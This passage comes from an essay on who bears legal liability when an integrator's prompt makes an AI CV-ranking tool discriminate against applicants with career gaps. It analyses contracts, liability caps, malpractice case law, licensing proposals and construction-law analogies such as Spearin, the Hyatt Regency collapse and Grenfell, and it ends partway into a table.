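After paying the applicants, the employer can seek to recover its losses from the consultancy under their contract. The amount it can recover depends on several terms the two sides agreed before anything went wrong.

The specification describes what the tool must do. If it requires only a ranking by suitability, a tool that marks candidates down for career gaps may comply. If it requires that a year's absence not change a candidate's score, supplying the same tool breaches the contract. During acceptance testing, the employer checks the tool against the specification and agrees to take it. After signing its acceptance, the employer may find it harder to complain about a fault that the tests should have revealed.

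A warranty is a promise about the quality of the work, for example that the tool will meet the specification or that the consultancy will use reasonable care and skill. These promises differ, because a careful consultancy can still deliver a tool that fails the specification. If the consultancy breaks its warranty, it normally has to correct the work or pay compensation, up to the liability cap.

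An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses or legal liability. It suits claims by outsiders, because the consultancy can promise in advance to pay whatever the employer owes to applicants. The employer can also agree to indemnify the consultancy. Some laws void indemnities for AI decisions. The parties need to state whether the liability cap applies to the indemnity. If it does, the employer may recover no more under the indemnity than under the warranty, even if the indemnity looks generous.

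A small consultancy may have too few assets to pay a claim, but its professional indemnity insurance can cover claims over negligent work, subject to limits and exclusions. Clients often require their suppliers to hold this insurance. The insurer pays only what the consultancy owes, so an employer that has agreed to a €200,000 liability cap cannot recover more than that, even if the policy covers €5 million.

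Either the employer or the consultancy usually also has a contract with the model developer, on terms that tend to be less favourable to the customer. According to Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, suppliers of standardised AI products still commonly disclaim responsibility for the output and make the customer responsible for its use. Large cloud providers' standard contracts contain similar disclaimers.

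### Dividing risk by who controls it

Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises both customers and vendors, thinks broad disclaimers are harder to defend when a vendor uses AI to carry out work for a particular client. Its proposal concerns the work produced, such as code or a financial model, but it could also apply to a configured system.

The firm distinguishes the risk in producing the work from the risk in how the customer later uses it. The vendor would be responsible for meeting the specification, using approved models and testing the result properly. The customer would be responsible for the data and instructions it supplies, changes after delivery, uses outside the agreed purpose, and decisions it agreed to review but didn't. For instance, the vendor pays if it delivers code with a security flaw, but the customer bears the risk if it changes the code without retesting it.

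The contract's general cap would still apply to ordinary defects, with correction as the first remedy. Separate or higher caps could apply to particular risks, including breaches of confidentiality, data protection or regulation. The €200,000 cap might therefore not limit what the employer could recover for a loss that the contract classed as a regulatory violation.

The division is harder to apply to the CV-ranking tool than to the security flaw. The consultant wrote the line about unbroken employment, so the consultancy appears to be responsible for it. But the managers had asked for reliable people who would stay, and the consultancy could argue that the line faithfully followed that instruction. The employer also owned the database, which had no field for explaining a gap. If the contract required recruiters to review the results, the consultancy could add that they approved the shortlists.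 The employer would answer that nobody had shown the recruiters the prompt or the candidates who ranked lower.

The problem of many hands therefore returns as a dispute between two companies. The applicants are still better off, because they don't have to wait for the dispute to be resolved. The companies can make a dispute less likely by agreeing in advance who must approve the wording of the prompt, and by recording the approval.

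### Who pays when the loss is €600,000

Suppose the employer owes the rejected applicants €600,000 in compensation. The consultancy's contract caps its liability at €200,000, and the model developer's terms set a cap of €20,000. The table shows who bears the loss in four situations, ignoring legal costs and assuming the courts enforce every term.

| Situation | Employer | Consultancy | Model developer |
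|---|---|---|---|
| Only the consultancy broke its contract | €400,000 | €200,000 | €0 |
| The consultancy and the developer both broke their contracts, and the employer holds the developer's contract | €380,000 | €200,000 | €20,000 |
| The consultancy and the developer both broke their contracts, and the consultancy holds the developer's contract | €400,000 | €180,000 | €20,000 |
| The employer's own data or instructions caused the loss, and its contracts exclude such claims | €600,000 | €0 | €0 |

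The top row fits the example best. The model followed its instruction, so the employer probably has no claim against the developer. The employer bears two-thirds of a loss that arose largely from a sentence its managers never read. If the consultancy persuades a court that the sentence expressed the managers' wishes, the employer bears the whole loss.

None of this affects the applicants as long as the employer can pay. They receive €600,000 in every row because a cap in someone else's contract does not limit what the employer owes them. This no longer holds if the employer is insolvent.

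Suppose the employer owes €6 million to creditors of equal rank, including €600,000 to the applicants, and has €300,000 left to pay them. Each creditor receives 5% of its claim, so the applicants get €30,000. The liquidator, who collects the insolvent company's assets for its creditors, may then claim against the consultancy. If the liquidator recovers the full €200,000, the fund grows to €500,000 and the applicants' share rises to €50,000, which still leaves them €550,000 short. Only €20,000 of the consultancy's payment has reached them, and the other €180,000 has gone to creditors such as the landlord and suppliers.

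Some indemnities cover only money that the client has already paid out, so an employer that cannot pay its applicants may have nothing to reclaim. If the employer has liability insurance, the applicants may be able to claim directly from the insurer, as some countries allow when the insured company is insolvent. Without insurance, they would need their own claim against the consultancy. Their recovery would then also depend on whether the law made each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss or only for its own share.

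### What a cap does to the integrator's incentives

A cap can also make the consultancy less careful. Suppose that testing the tool on pairs of CVs that differed only in a year's absence would have cost €20,000 and reduced the chance of the €600,000 loss from 10% to 2%. The test would lower the expected loss by 8% of €600,000, or €48,000, so it is worth doing. But because the consultancy can lose no more than €200,000, the test would save it only €16,000 on average. A consultancy that considered only its own liability would skip the test.

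Supporters of the contractual approach can reasonably reply that the employer bears the remaining €400,000, so the test would save it €32,000 on average and it would gain by paying the consultancy to run it. The parties could also keep a cap, since with these figures any cap above €250,000 would make the test worthwhile for the consultancy. Morgan Lewis reports that vendors also object that open-ended liability can be hard to reconcile with their fees. A consultancy facing unlimited claims might charge much more or decline the project. A firm that depends on recommendations also has reasons beyond its liability to avoid a public failure.

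This reply assumes that the employer knows which test to buy, but in the example neither side thought of the test. The consultancy was better placed to think of it because it had more experience of such tools, while the employer had more money at stake. A contract can transfer money between them after a failure more easily than it can supply the missing knowledge beforehand.

### Clients who cannot bargain

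The contractual approach works best for large clients with good lawyers. Morgan Lewis finds that "sophisticated customers" increasingly seek accuracy standards, testing obligations and meaningful remedies. A community bank or regional health system may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Even if it can negotiate, it may not know what to ask for.

Even a client with bargaining power may struggle to get the information it needs. Reed and colleagues note that a deployer could in theory require its integrator to disclose the system's risks, and the integrator could require the same of the developer. In practice, confidentiality limits what suppliers will share. The approach also assumes that the client can specify what it wants to know and that the supplier understands why. For AI agents, suppliers are likely to resist making promises about performance, because the main risk is an action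 that neither they nor the client can predict.

Regulators can strengthen clients' bargaining position by requiring every firm in a sector to demand the same terms. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does this when financial firms outsource their IT. A firm must ensure that its supplier discloses developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial clients, according to Reed and colleagues. A small bank therefore gets protection it probably could not have negotiated alone. An ordinary employer buying a recruitment tool has no equivalent rule to rely on.

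### What the victim does not get

The applicants are not parties to the contract between the employer and the consultancy, so they had no say in the cap and usually cannot enforce the warranty. This costs them no money while the employer is solvent, but it may deny them an explanation. The two companies can settle privately, or the employer can decide that a claim is not worth the legal fees. Either way, the consultant may never have to explain the line about unbroken employment to anyone outside the two firms, even though other clients may be using a tool with the same line.

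The Hamm case suggests that pressure on the deployer can still get a system corrected quickly. Aesthetify had its chatbot switched off and reconfigured soon after the association's letter, although nobody had sued the consultancy. Such pressure works when the deployer knows what is wrong and can get someone to fix it. It is less reliable when the fault is hidden in a ranking and the consultant's contract has ended.

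### Keeping the deployer first in line

Reed and colleagues propose a compromise for regulated activities such as banking, in which the deployer answers first but the integrator's part is recognised. They put the deployer first because it governs the service in which the AI acts, even though it cannot control everything the AI does. Regulators would then weigh what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, without reducing the deployer's responsibility.

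They argue that the other parties should be added because putting all the risk on a bank makes it liable for dangers its suppliers created and that it may be unable to control. This allocation can also discourage monitoring, because a firm that looks closely for faults creates evidence that it knew about them.

The deployer's responsibility may also be weaker than it looks. Data-protection law makes the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data responsible for the result, and regulators have refused to accept an AI system's autonomy as an excuse. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked people from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data-protection regulator rejected this. Reed and colleagues observe, however, that regulators often go easier on firms that followed official guidance,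 and find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. They conclude that in practice the duty is closer to due diligence than to a guarantee. A deployer might therefore avoid a serious penalty by showing that it had sensible procedures, while the integrator whose mistake caused the harm faced no regulator.

For duties that require reasonable care, Reed and colleagues suggest asking whether the AI performed at least as well as a human would have in the same situation. A careful recruiter might have asked about a year's gap in a CV, so the CV-ranking tool would probably fail this test. The test would help show that something went wrong, but not whether the employer or the consultancy should have prevented it.

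The paper considers how regulators could reach suppliers. They could work through contracts, as the FCA does, or publish guidance on what information firms should obtain. Guidance would not oblige suppliers to provide it, but would make a refusal harder to defend in negotiations. Regulators could also supervise suppliers directly. The UK Treasury can already designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Reed and colleagues expect the major model developers to become candidates, but a consultancy that configures a tool for one regional bank would almost certainly not qualify. For most integrators, the contractual route is therefore more relevant than direct supervision, and it leaves them answerable to their client rather than to the people the system harms.

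## The view that integrators should owe a professional's duty of care

Under the contractual approach, the employer and the consultancy agree how careful the consultancy must be and how much it will pay if it fails. Clients of doctors, lawyers and accountants have more protection, because these professionals must by law show the skill and care of a competent member of their profession, and courts rarely let them contract out of that duty. Some writers argue that people who build or configure AI systems should owe a similar duty.

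The argument is that clients depend on the consultant's expertise. An employer whose staff can't build a CV-ranking tool can't easily judge one either. The consultant has usually seen how models respond to instructions on other projects, and is better placed than the employer's managers to foresee that a model could rank candidates lower for having taken parental leave.

### The clothing printer and its consultants

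The closest precedent is *Diversified Graphics, Ltd. v. Groves* (1989), in which the Eighth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered computer advice from the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. Diversified Graphics, which printed and made clothing, had no computer expertise and wanted a "turnkey" system, one that its existing staff could run without much training. The system it bought was hard to operate and did not meet its needs. Ernst & Whinney replied that it had only assessed the company's needs, prepared a request for bids and recommended a vendor, and that the company's own managers had then made unwise decisions.

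The jury rejected the claim for breach of contract but found the firm negligent. It put the loss at $150,000 and assigned 55% of the fault to the firm and 45% to the client, so the client received $82,500. A client can therefore lose a contract claim and still recover for negligence, and a negligent professional may have to pay only part of the loss.

On appeal, the firm argued for the ordinary standard of care. The judges applied a professional standard, because the client had hired the firm for its superior knowledge. They found evidence of that standard in the firm's practice guidelines, which incorporated the accounting profession's rules for advisory work. Those rules require consultants to understand the technical subject, gather enough data to support their recommendations, and tell the client about all significant matters relating to the results. The consultant who built the CV-ranking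 tool would struggle to meet the last requirement, because they never pointed out the line about unbroken employment to the managers.

### Why most courts have refused

Few clients have won such cases. Kaner's *Computer Malpractice* (1996) counted between one and five successful malpractice suits over computer services in the United States, depending on the definition. Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (2018) reports that US courts have almost universally rejected the idea.

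In an early case, *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a salesman studied Chatlos's business and recommended a computer system that never performed several of the promised functions. The court held the seller liable for breach of contract but declined to create a new kind of negligence claim. It reasoned that work does not carry greater liability merely because it is technically complex and important to business.

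A federal court in New Jersey gave a fuller reason in *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992). Applying New York law, it said a profession has extensive formal training, a licence, a code of ethics stricter than market norms, a system of discipline and a duty to put social responsibility before profit. The judge reasoned that clients can trust professionals because of these safeguards but have no such basis for trusting a computer consultant. A New York appeals court later confirmed in *Rosenblatt & Co. v. Davidge Data Systems Corp.* that the state does not recognise malpractice claims against computer consultants.

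This reasoning makes the client's protection depend on how an occupation is organised, although the client may rely on the advice just as much either way. It can also produce odd results. Three years after the Eighth Circuit's decision, a New York court dismissed a malpractice claim against Ernst & Young, the successor to Ernst & Whinney, over similar computer advice, even though the firm was also the client's accountant.

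Levy and Bell (1990), in *Software Product Liability*, read the Eighth Circuit's decision as covering only people who give computer advice as part of a regulated profession. On that reading, an accounting firm such as PwC might owe a professional's duty when it configures an AI system, while a software company doing the same work would not. The client would struggle to understand this distinction.

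A few courts have looked instead at what the consultant promised. In *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil* (1986), an Indiana court compared a company commissioning custom software to a patient seeking treatment. The programmers had claimed expertise they knew they lacked, and should have known that the client was relying on it. In *Invacare v. Sperry*, the court accepted that computer malpractice was not a valid claim but allowed one for ordinary negligence. The client had alleged that the defendant recommended a system so inadequate that no reasonable person would have done so.

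The label seems to matter less where a contract already contains a duty of care. *Duty to Advise and Warn*, from the British Society for Computers and Law, describes a dispute in which the client eventually scrapped the system its consultant had recommended. The consultant accepted that the law implied a duty of reasonable skill and care into their contract. Such a duty protects the client but not the people the client's system affects.

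### When the loss is only money

In the United States, the economic loss rule is a further obstacle to negligence claims. *The Economic Loss Rule* (Farnsworth, 2015) defines pure economic loss as financial loss without personal injury or property damage. Courts disagree about how far the rule extends. Farnsworth defends a narrow version, under which one party to a contract cannot sue the other in negligence for pure economic loss that arises from negotiating or performing it. A buyer whose builder carelessly delays a house must therefore rely on the contract, but a customer can also sue for negligence if a mover drops a box on their foot.

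The reasoning is that people entering a transaction can consider financial risks in advance and divide them as they wish, and a negligence claim would let the disappointed side escape the bargain. The main exception covers professionals' clients, who probably can't negotiate effectively over work that requires special training and complex judgment. Many people who hire integrators are in the same position, but courts have usually limited the exception to licensed occupations.

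Professional status could therefore decide whether the consultancy's liability cap holds. Primerus' *IT/Computer Malpractice* notes that a client who cannot sue for professional negligence may have only a contract claim, which the contract may limit. According to Kaner, courts in malpractice cases refuse to enforce such limits because they consider them contrary to public policy. If a court divided the employer's €600,000 loss in the same proportions as the jury in Diversified Graphics, the consultancy would owe €330,000 without the cap, instead of €200,000.

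Contract law gives a dependent client some protection. Jones Day's *Be Wary of Warranties for Software Design* explains that a supplier may implicitly promise that software will suit the buyer's purpose if it knows that purpose and knows the buyer is relying on its skill. But suppliers can disclaim this promise. In California, the promise also may not cover custom software design, because it comes from a code that governs sales of goods and courts tend to treat such design as a service.

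The rejected applicants have no contract with the consultancy, so the narrow version of the rule does not block their claim. But, as Farnsworth explains, people do not owe strangers a general duty to avoid causing them financial loss. The applicants would need to give the court a specific reason to recognise a duty in their case.

The usual reason is that the defendant invited the claimant to rely on its work. Investors can sue an accountant whose careless audit was meant to persuade them to buy shares. The applicants did not rely on the consultancy in this way. They are closer to the builder in another of Farnsworth's examples. A town hires a consultant to assess the builder's work, the consultant wrongly reports that it is substandard, and the builder has to pay to redo it. The builder cannot sue the consultant because the report was for the town's benefit. The CV-ranking tool also assessed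 people for someone else's benefit.

A test based on foreseeable harm would help the applicants more, since the consultant could easily have foreseen that low scores would keep people from getting interviews. But according to a court opinion in the casebook chapter *Economic Harm*, only two US jurisdictions had adopted that test for accountants' liability to third parties.

Where no settled rule applies, Farnsworth recommends asking whether the claimants could have protected themselves by contract, whether liability would be open-ended, and whether the defendant would otherwise have too little reason to take care. The applicants could not have bargained with the consultancy, which favours them. Their number is large but countable, although it would grow if the consultancy reused the prompt for other clients. On incentives, the consultancy could reply that the employer can sue it. The applicants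 could answer that the cap makes this threat much weaker. A court could reasonably decide either way, but existing cases suggest that the applicants would probably lose a negligence claim. (They may have other claims, for example under discrimination law.)

The economic loss rule would not stop a patient from suing over an injury caused by a badly configured hospital system. People owe a general duty of care to avoid causing physical harm, even to strangers. A professional's duty owed only to clients would therefore add little for patients and might add nothing for job applicants.

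### Licensing the people who build AI systems

Licensing would give computer consultants the safeguards that the New York courts found missing. In the *Washington University Law Review* in 2025, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposed requiring AI engineers to have a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to train, demonstrate their competence and follow technical and ethical standards that the profession would write and update. An engineer who fell below the minimum standard could lose the right to practise.

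Sharma's main example is the rush to build medical AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, some in four weeks, and later studies found basic errors in how they had trained or tested them. Hospitals had already used some of the tools on patients. Sharma argues that licensed engineers would have hesitated to sell them, and that a licence would give engineers a reason to refuse an employer's order to release unsafe work.

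The proposal would also let members of the public complain to professional tribunals. A rejected applicant might then get the consultant to explain the line about unbroken employment without having to prove a contract or a financial loss. This would fill part of the accountability gap, though a disciplinary hearing might not get the applicant any compensation.

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) takes a narrower position. It would apply engineering licensure standards to people who "consult, design, develop, or oversee" AI systems that directly affect public safety. It also wants integration and upgrades to meet the same standard of care as the original launch, a requirement that would cover much of an integrator's work.

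Whether either proposal covers a prompt engineer depends on the work they do, not their job title. Sharma's proposal would probably cover a consultant who builds and sells a configured tool, but perhaps not an employee who writes prompts for the employer's own use. NSPE's position would cover a consultant or staff member who configures a hospital's emergency triage system. It would probably not cover the CV-ranking tool, because unfair hiring is not normally a public safety matter.

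The title "engineer" could still cause legal trouble. Kaner, a lawyer who also worked in software quality, warned that people who use it might be representing themselves as members of a licensed profession. Californian law made it an offence to use the title "quality engineer" without registration, and Kaner decided not to renew a certificate that gave him that title.

### Whether good configuration has a standard

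A licensing body would need a standard of good work, and Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, doubts that AI has a mature enough one. Choi also argues that a professional's duty is different in kind from an ordinary one, whereas Levy and Bell, like the New York courts, describe it as higher. A jury in an ordinary negligence case may decide that a common practice is unreasonable, but in a malpractice case it decides only whether the professional departed from customary practice, usually on the evidence of experts.

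Choi thinks this deference makes sense when the work requires judgment because the science is uncertain, some bad outcomes are unavoidable, and society needs the service anyway. Choi does not require a licence. Software developers meet all three conditions, in Choi's view, but people who train AI models are a harder case, partly because AI services were not yet essential in 2024. For now, Choi prefers strict liability, under which those responsible pay for harm even if they took care. Lawmakers took the same approach to early aviation. Rebecca Crootof, reviewing the article for Jotwell, agreed that strict liability was preferable in the near term.

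Integrators do not fit neatly into either of Choi's groups. Like a programmer, the consultant writes instructions for a purpose, but a trained model interprets them and may apply them in ways nobody intended. Software development offers little guidance on what counts as careful work. In a primer for Lawfare, Choi notes that long efforts to define "reasonable" software development have not produced agreement, and that there is little evidence that any one approach is safer than the others.

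The customary standard could even protect the consultant. If few consultancies test how their tools treat career gaps, an expert could truthfully say that omitting the test was normal. A jury bound by custom would have to accept that excuse, even if it could have rejected it under ordinary reasonable care. Supporters of professional status should therefore be careful about asking for a version in which custom sets the standard.

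Sharma replies to Choi that the lack of agreed standards is a reason to create a profession, because the profession's institutions would force engineers to develop them. Courts can also help to build standards case by case. In Diversified Graphics, the judges used the trial evidence to describe what supplying a turnkey system required. *Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026) examines how courts use standards, and distinguishes legally adopted standards, consensus standards, company policies and custom. An integrator's own testing manual could therefore become evidence against it. This might discourage some firms from writing one, but a firm without any written procedure would find it harder to show that it had been careful.

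Standards set through litigation develop slowly, particularly if consultancies and their clients settle privately. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence US judges, may speed this up with its project on civil liability for AI. Choi's curriculum vitae lists an advisory role on the project since 2025.

Another option is to hold integrators to the standard of care expected in the work that the system takes over. Levy and Bell describe a 1985 ruling by the US tax authority on a program that produced an incorrect tax return because its developer had not updated it for a change in the law. The authority treated the developer as a tax preparer, who could be penalized for negligence. A court could similarly ask what a careful recruiter would do on seeing a gap in a CV. Levy and Bell worry that this may be unfair to programmers who merely rely on what experts tell them. That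 objection is weaker for an integrator who works alongside the recruiters and can ask them.

Courts may be able to judge obvious mistakes before a complete standard exists. Choi would apply ordinary reasonable care wherever experts can agree on a baseline, and defer to custom only on disputed questions of judgment. For example, specialists may disagree about the best model for ranking CVs, but they are much less likely to disagree about whether to test a rule that favours unbroken employment on people who have taken leave.

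### Small firms and junior staff

Licensing, insurance and more testing would cost small consultancies proportionately more than large ones. The €20,000 test in the earlier example could use up much of the fee for a modest project. Large firms might welcome rules that drive out smaller competitors, and Sharma acknowledges that professional licensing can restrict competition. If small consultancies left the market, a regional employer might have to pay more or let an inexperienced employee configure the tool.

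The duty would cost less to meet if it scaled with the possible harm, since a tool that drafts meeting notes needs less testing than one that decides who gets an interview. This would not help a small firm that wants to take on high-stakes work cheaply, but such a firm has a weak claim to an exemption, because job applicants lose as much from a small consultancy's mistake as from a large one's.

A duty on individuals could also punish the wrong person. Suppose a junior analyst at the consultancy typed the line about unbroken employment after a manager passed on the employer's wishes. The analyst's name would be in the file, while the people who set the deadline and decided against more testing might leave no such record. Sharma answers that a licence would help engineers refuse bad instructions, but this is more convincing for a senior engineer with other job offers than for a new analyst.

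Putting the duty to pay on the firm would be fairer. Diversified Graphics sued all of Ernst & Whinney's partners together, through the firm's chairman, without having to single out the person who had advised it. A firm can buy insurance, supervise its staff and refund a fee, and it decides how much time a project gets. Any licence could belong to the person with authority to approve the system, much as a senior engineer approves the design of a building. If an employee of the deployer wrote the prompt, the deployer would normally be liable for the mistake anyway, so a personal duty to pay would rarely help the applicants.

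### What a competent integrator would have tested

The Eighth Circuit said that a careful supplier of a turnkey system would set out the client's needs in detail, scrutinise vendors, run the new system in parallel with the old one, and document how it works. These steps apply fairly easily to the CV-ranking tool.

The consultant would first have asked the managers what they meant by "reliable", and shown them the instruction along with some of the candidates who ranked lower because of it. A manager who approved the words "long, unbroken employment" might have reacted differently on seeing that a strong candidate had dropped forty places because of a year of cancer treatment.

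The consultant's only test compared the tool's rankings with the recruiters' past choices. Close agreement can be misleading when most applicants are rejected. Suppose 400 people apply and the recruiters and the tool each shortlist twenty. If the two lists share only ten names, they match on 380 of the 400 applicants, or 95%, even though the tool has missed half of the people the recruiters wanted. Choi notes that measures of particular kinds of error may be more meaningful than overall accuracy, and that historical data may not represent the real world.

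The paired-CV test from the earlier example would be more informative with several versions of the same CV: one with no gap, one with an unexplained gap, and others with a gap attributed to illness, parental leave or redundancy. The consultant would run them with and without the line in the prompt, because the model might penalise gaps even without that instruction. The most useful result would be the number of candidates who dropped out of the top twenty, because they would lose an interview.

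For the parallel run, recruiters would shortlist for a few vacancies by hand before seeing the tool's ranking. They would then read the CVs on only one list and a random sample of those on neither. This could reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for, including the database's lack of a field for explaining a gap. The consultant would give the employer these tests and the reason for each instruction, so that its staff could repeat the tests when the model changed or when they used the tool for a different kind of job.

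Even a consultant who did all this could miss something. For instance, the model might favour a writing style more common among graduates of certain universities, and reasonable tests might not detect it. A professional's duty would not make the consultant liable for every such failure. The line about unbroken employment is a much easier case, because even a simple test would have exposed its effect.

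## The view from construction law that each role should carry its own duty

A professional's duty of care concerns one adviser at a time, but buildings and configured AI systems both have many contributors. An owner commissions a building, architects and engineers design it, a main contractor organises the work, and subcontractors supply and fit most of the parts. Any of them can make a mistake that the others then rely on. Courts and lawmakers have spent more than a century dividing responsibility among these people. Their experience suggests addressing the problem of many hands by giving each role its own duty and settling in advance who holds that role.

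Applying construction law to integrators is only an analogy, and buildings differ from language models in several ways that affect the analogy. Construction law is still worth examining because builders have had disputes much like the one between the employer and its consultancy.

### Who answers for the plans

The leading American case on faulty plans is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin, a contractor, agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard following the government's plans. The plans required him to move a section of sewer that crossed the site, and specified the new section's location, size and material. He built it as specified, and the government accepted it.

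About a year later, heavy rain coincided with a high tide. The new section burst and the excavation flooded. The cause was a dam inside a larger connecting sewer, outside Spearin's working area. The dam was not on any of the plans, and neither side had known about it. Government officials knew that the sewers had overflowed in earlier years, but nobody had told Spearin. He refused to continue unless the government made the sewers safe or accepted the risk. The government insisted that the problem was his, and after fifteen months it cancelled the contract.

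Repairing the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875. The government had to pay Spearin $141,180.86, including $60,000 for the profit he would have made. The Court held that a contractor who must follow the owner's plans is not responsible for defects in them. The government had prescribed the details of the sewer, and in doing so had implicitly promised that the sewer would be adequate. The contract also required Spearin to examine the site and check the plans, but these general clauses did not make him responsible for whether the design would work. American courts still apply the rule, and a federal appeals court quoted *United States v. Spearin* in 2025.

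The rule depends on how much the client prescribed. A contractor who promises a result for a fixed price normally bears the cost of unexpected difficulties. The Court added that Spearin might have borne the risk posed by the sewers if the contract had not told him how to move one of them.

Under this distinction, the consultancy would answer for the CV-ranking tool's line about unbroken employment. The managers set a goal when they asked for reliable people who would stay, and the consultant chose how to pursue it. If the managers had written the line and required the consultant to use it, the employer would answer instead.

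The employer's database, which had no field for explaining a gap, is more like the hidden dam, because the consultant had to work with it. If the contract required the consultant to use that database, the employer would have implicitly promised that it was good enough for ranking candidates. A standard clause requiring the consultant to check the employer's data would not cancel that promise. A consultant who noticed the missing field and kept quiet would have a weaker case, since Spearin's contract required him to report any discrepancies he found.

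Spearin's case settles only which party to a contract bears the loss. It gives the rejected applicants no claim against either company.

### One firm for design and construction

The dispute over the sewer was possible because one party designed the dock and another built it. Under a design-build contract, one firm does both and answers to the client for both, so if the building leaks, the client doesn't have to prove whether the drawings or the workmanship caused it.

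An employer that hired OpenAI's own engineers to build its CV-ranking tool would have a similar arrangement. The same corporate group would have supplied the model, written the system prompt and run the tests, so it could not blame an outside developer for the model or an outside consultant for the prompt. The employer would still answer for what it controlled itself, such as the database and the cut-off of twenty names.

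A drawback of the arrangement is that it removes an independent designer who might notice when the builder departs from the design. The consultancy in the example already worked without such a check, because it wrote the prompt and also chose the test for it.

### The steel rods at the Hyatt Regency

On 17 July 1981, two walkways suspended above the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowd attending a dance. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) reported 113 deaths. Later accounts give 114 deaths and more than 180 injuries.

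The engineers' drawings showed the two walkways, one directly above the other, hanging from the same long steel rods. Each walkway would rest on its own nuts, so the nuts under the upper walkway would hold up only that walkway. Havens Steel, which was making the steelwork, had difficulty fabricating this design and proposed two sets of shorter rods, one to hang the upper walkway from the roof and the other to hang the lower walkway from the upper one.

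The change roughly doubled the load on the connections under the upper walkway, because they now had to hold up both walkways. It was as if two people were hanging from a rope and the lower one let go and grabbed the other's ankles. The change looked harmless because the roof would still carry the same weight.

The original design was also too weak. The National Bureau of Standards estimated that its connections would have had about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code. They could still have carried the people on the walkways that evening, but with the change, the walkways could barely support their own weight.

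The structural engineering firm and the fabricator each thought the other had designed the connection. Daniel Duncan, the firm's project engineer, testified that he had expected the fabricator to do it, which was common practice. But his drawings left out the loads and made the connection look finished, so the fabricator assumed Duncan had designed it. STRUCTURE, a magazine for structural engineers, concludes in its legal analysis that because the drawings were ambiguous, neither firm designed the connection.

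Staff changes had made such a misunderstanding more likely. *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* (Bernhardt, 2016) recounts that the first project engineer and the senior designer left the engineering firm early in the work, and that the fabricator passed its unfinished drawings to an outside company. The engineers had also asked the fabricator to formally request the change of rods, but it never did.

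Several people came close to finding the error. An architect asked Duncan whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said it was, apparently without doing the necessary calculations. A technician in his firm asked about the change and was told it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". After the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid the firm to check the design of the whole atrium. Its engineers reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but they had checked only the steel in the roof.

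Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of Duncan and Jack Gillum, the firm's president, along with the firm's certificate. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld all three revocations in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). Gillum had put his professional seal on the drawings. Under state law, an engineer who seals drawings is responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaims part of it in writing, so Gillum answered for Duncan's mistakes as well as his own.

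The engineers argued that it was customary to rely on fabricators for such connections. The court called this irrelevant because a statute made the engineer responsible. A statutory duty for integrators would similarly stop a consultant from citing custom to excuse a missing test.

The court also held that the board could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had never fallen, because they had breached their duty when the faulty design went into the building. By the same reasoning, a regulator could act against a careless prompt before anyone proved that a particular applicant had lost an interview because of it. But the firm that had suggested the change largely escaped professional discipline, because Missouri did not require a steel fabricator's employees to hold engineering licences. Victims and their families received more than $100 million in damages, according to Bernhardt,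 but a grand jury found no evidence that the design professionals had acted illegally.

The line about unbroken employment arose in a similar way to the change of rods, because it seemed to mean the same thing as the managers' request. The managers and the consultant could each assume that the other had considered its effect on people returning from leave. A rule like Missouri's would require one named person to approve the whole configuration, including the prompt, the cut-off and the way recruiters review the results. That person would have to answer for how these choices combined, which nobody did in the example.

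### Firms that each relied on another

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in combustible panels, which the public inquiry found to be the primary cause of the disaster.

When the Grenfell Tower inquiry turned to the building's refurbishment in 2020, its chief lawyer, Richard Millett, said that every firm with a material part in the work had argued in detail that it had relied on others. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that, on the firms' accounts, what happened was always "someone else's fault". *Grenfell Tower firms accused of merry-go-round of buck passing* (Morby, 2020) reports that Millett named one exception, the local council's building control department, which admitted that it had failed to ensure that the work complied with the regulations.

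The Grenfell inquiry's final report, published in 2024, found that the architect, Studio E, bore a "very significant degree of responsibility", according to Building Design's *Grenfell Inquiry report*. The inquiry did not accept Studio E's argument that its role was to guide the building's appearance and that other firms were responsible for fire safety. It found that a reasonably competent architect would have recognised the danger of the panels and warned the client, according to the architecture magazine Dezeen.

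The inquiry also criticised the main contractor, Rydon, and the cladding subcontractor, Harley. It found that both firms and Studio E had taken a casual approach to their contracts, and had either not properly understood their obligations or paid little attention to them. Each assumed that another firm was dealing with fire safety. The RIBA Journal, published for British architects, quotes the inquiry's warning that everyone on a complex project must "understand clearly what they have agreed to do".

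The consultancy could offer an excuse much like Studio E's, that its job was to make the ranking match the recruiters' judgment and that the employer was responsible for complying with discrimination law. The inquiry's reasoning suggests that someone who writes an instruction to make a ranking more accurate still has to notice whom it excludes, just as someone who chooses a building component for its appearance still has to notice that it is combustible.

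Grenfell is also evidence against relying too heavily on assigned roles. Rydon had a design-build contract, so it was formally answerable to the client for both the design and the work. British law also gave clients, designers and contractors separate safety duties before the refurbishment began. The firms' misunderstandings occurred despite the contract and the law.

### Britain's duties for clients, designers and contractors

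The current version of those safety duties is in *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015*, which apply in England, Scotland and Wales. They assign duties by what a person does on a project, whatever their job title. The table draws on the regulations and the regulator's guidance, HSE's *Summary of duties under Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 (CDM 2015)*, and shows how each duty might apply to the CV-ranking tool.

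| Role | Main duties in building | Possible equivalent for the CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
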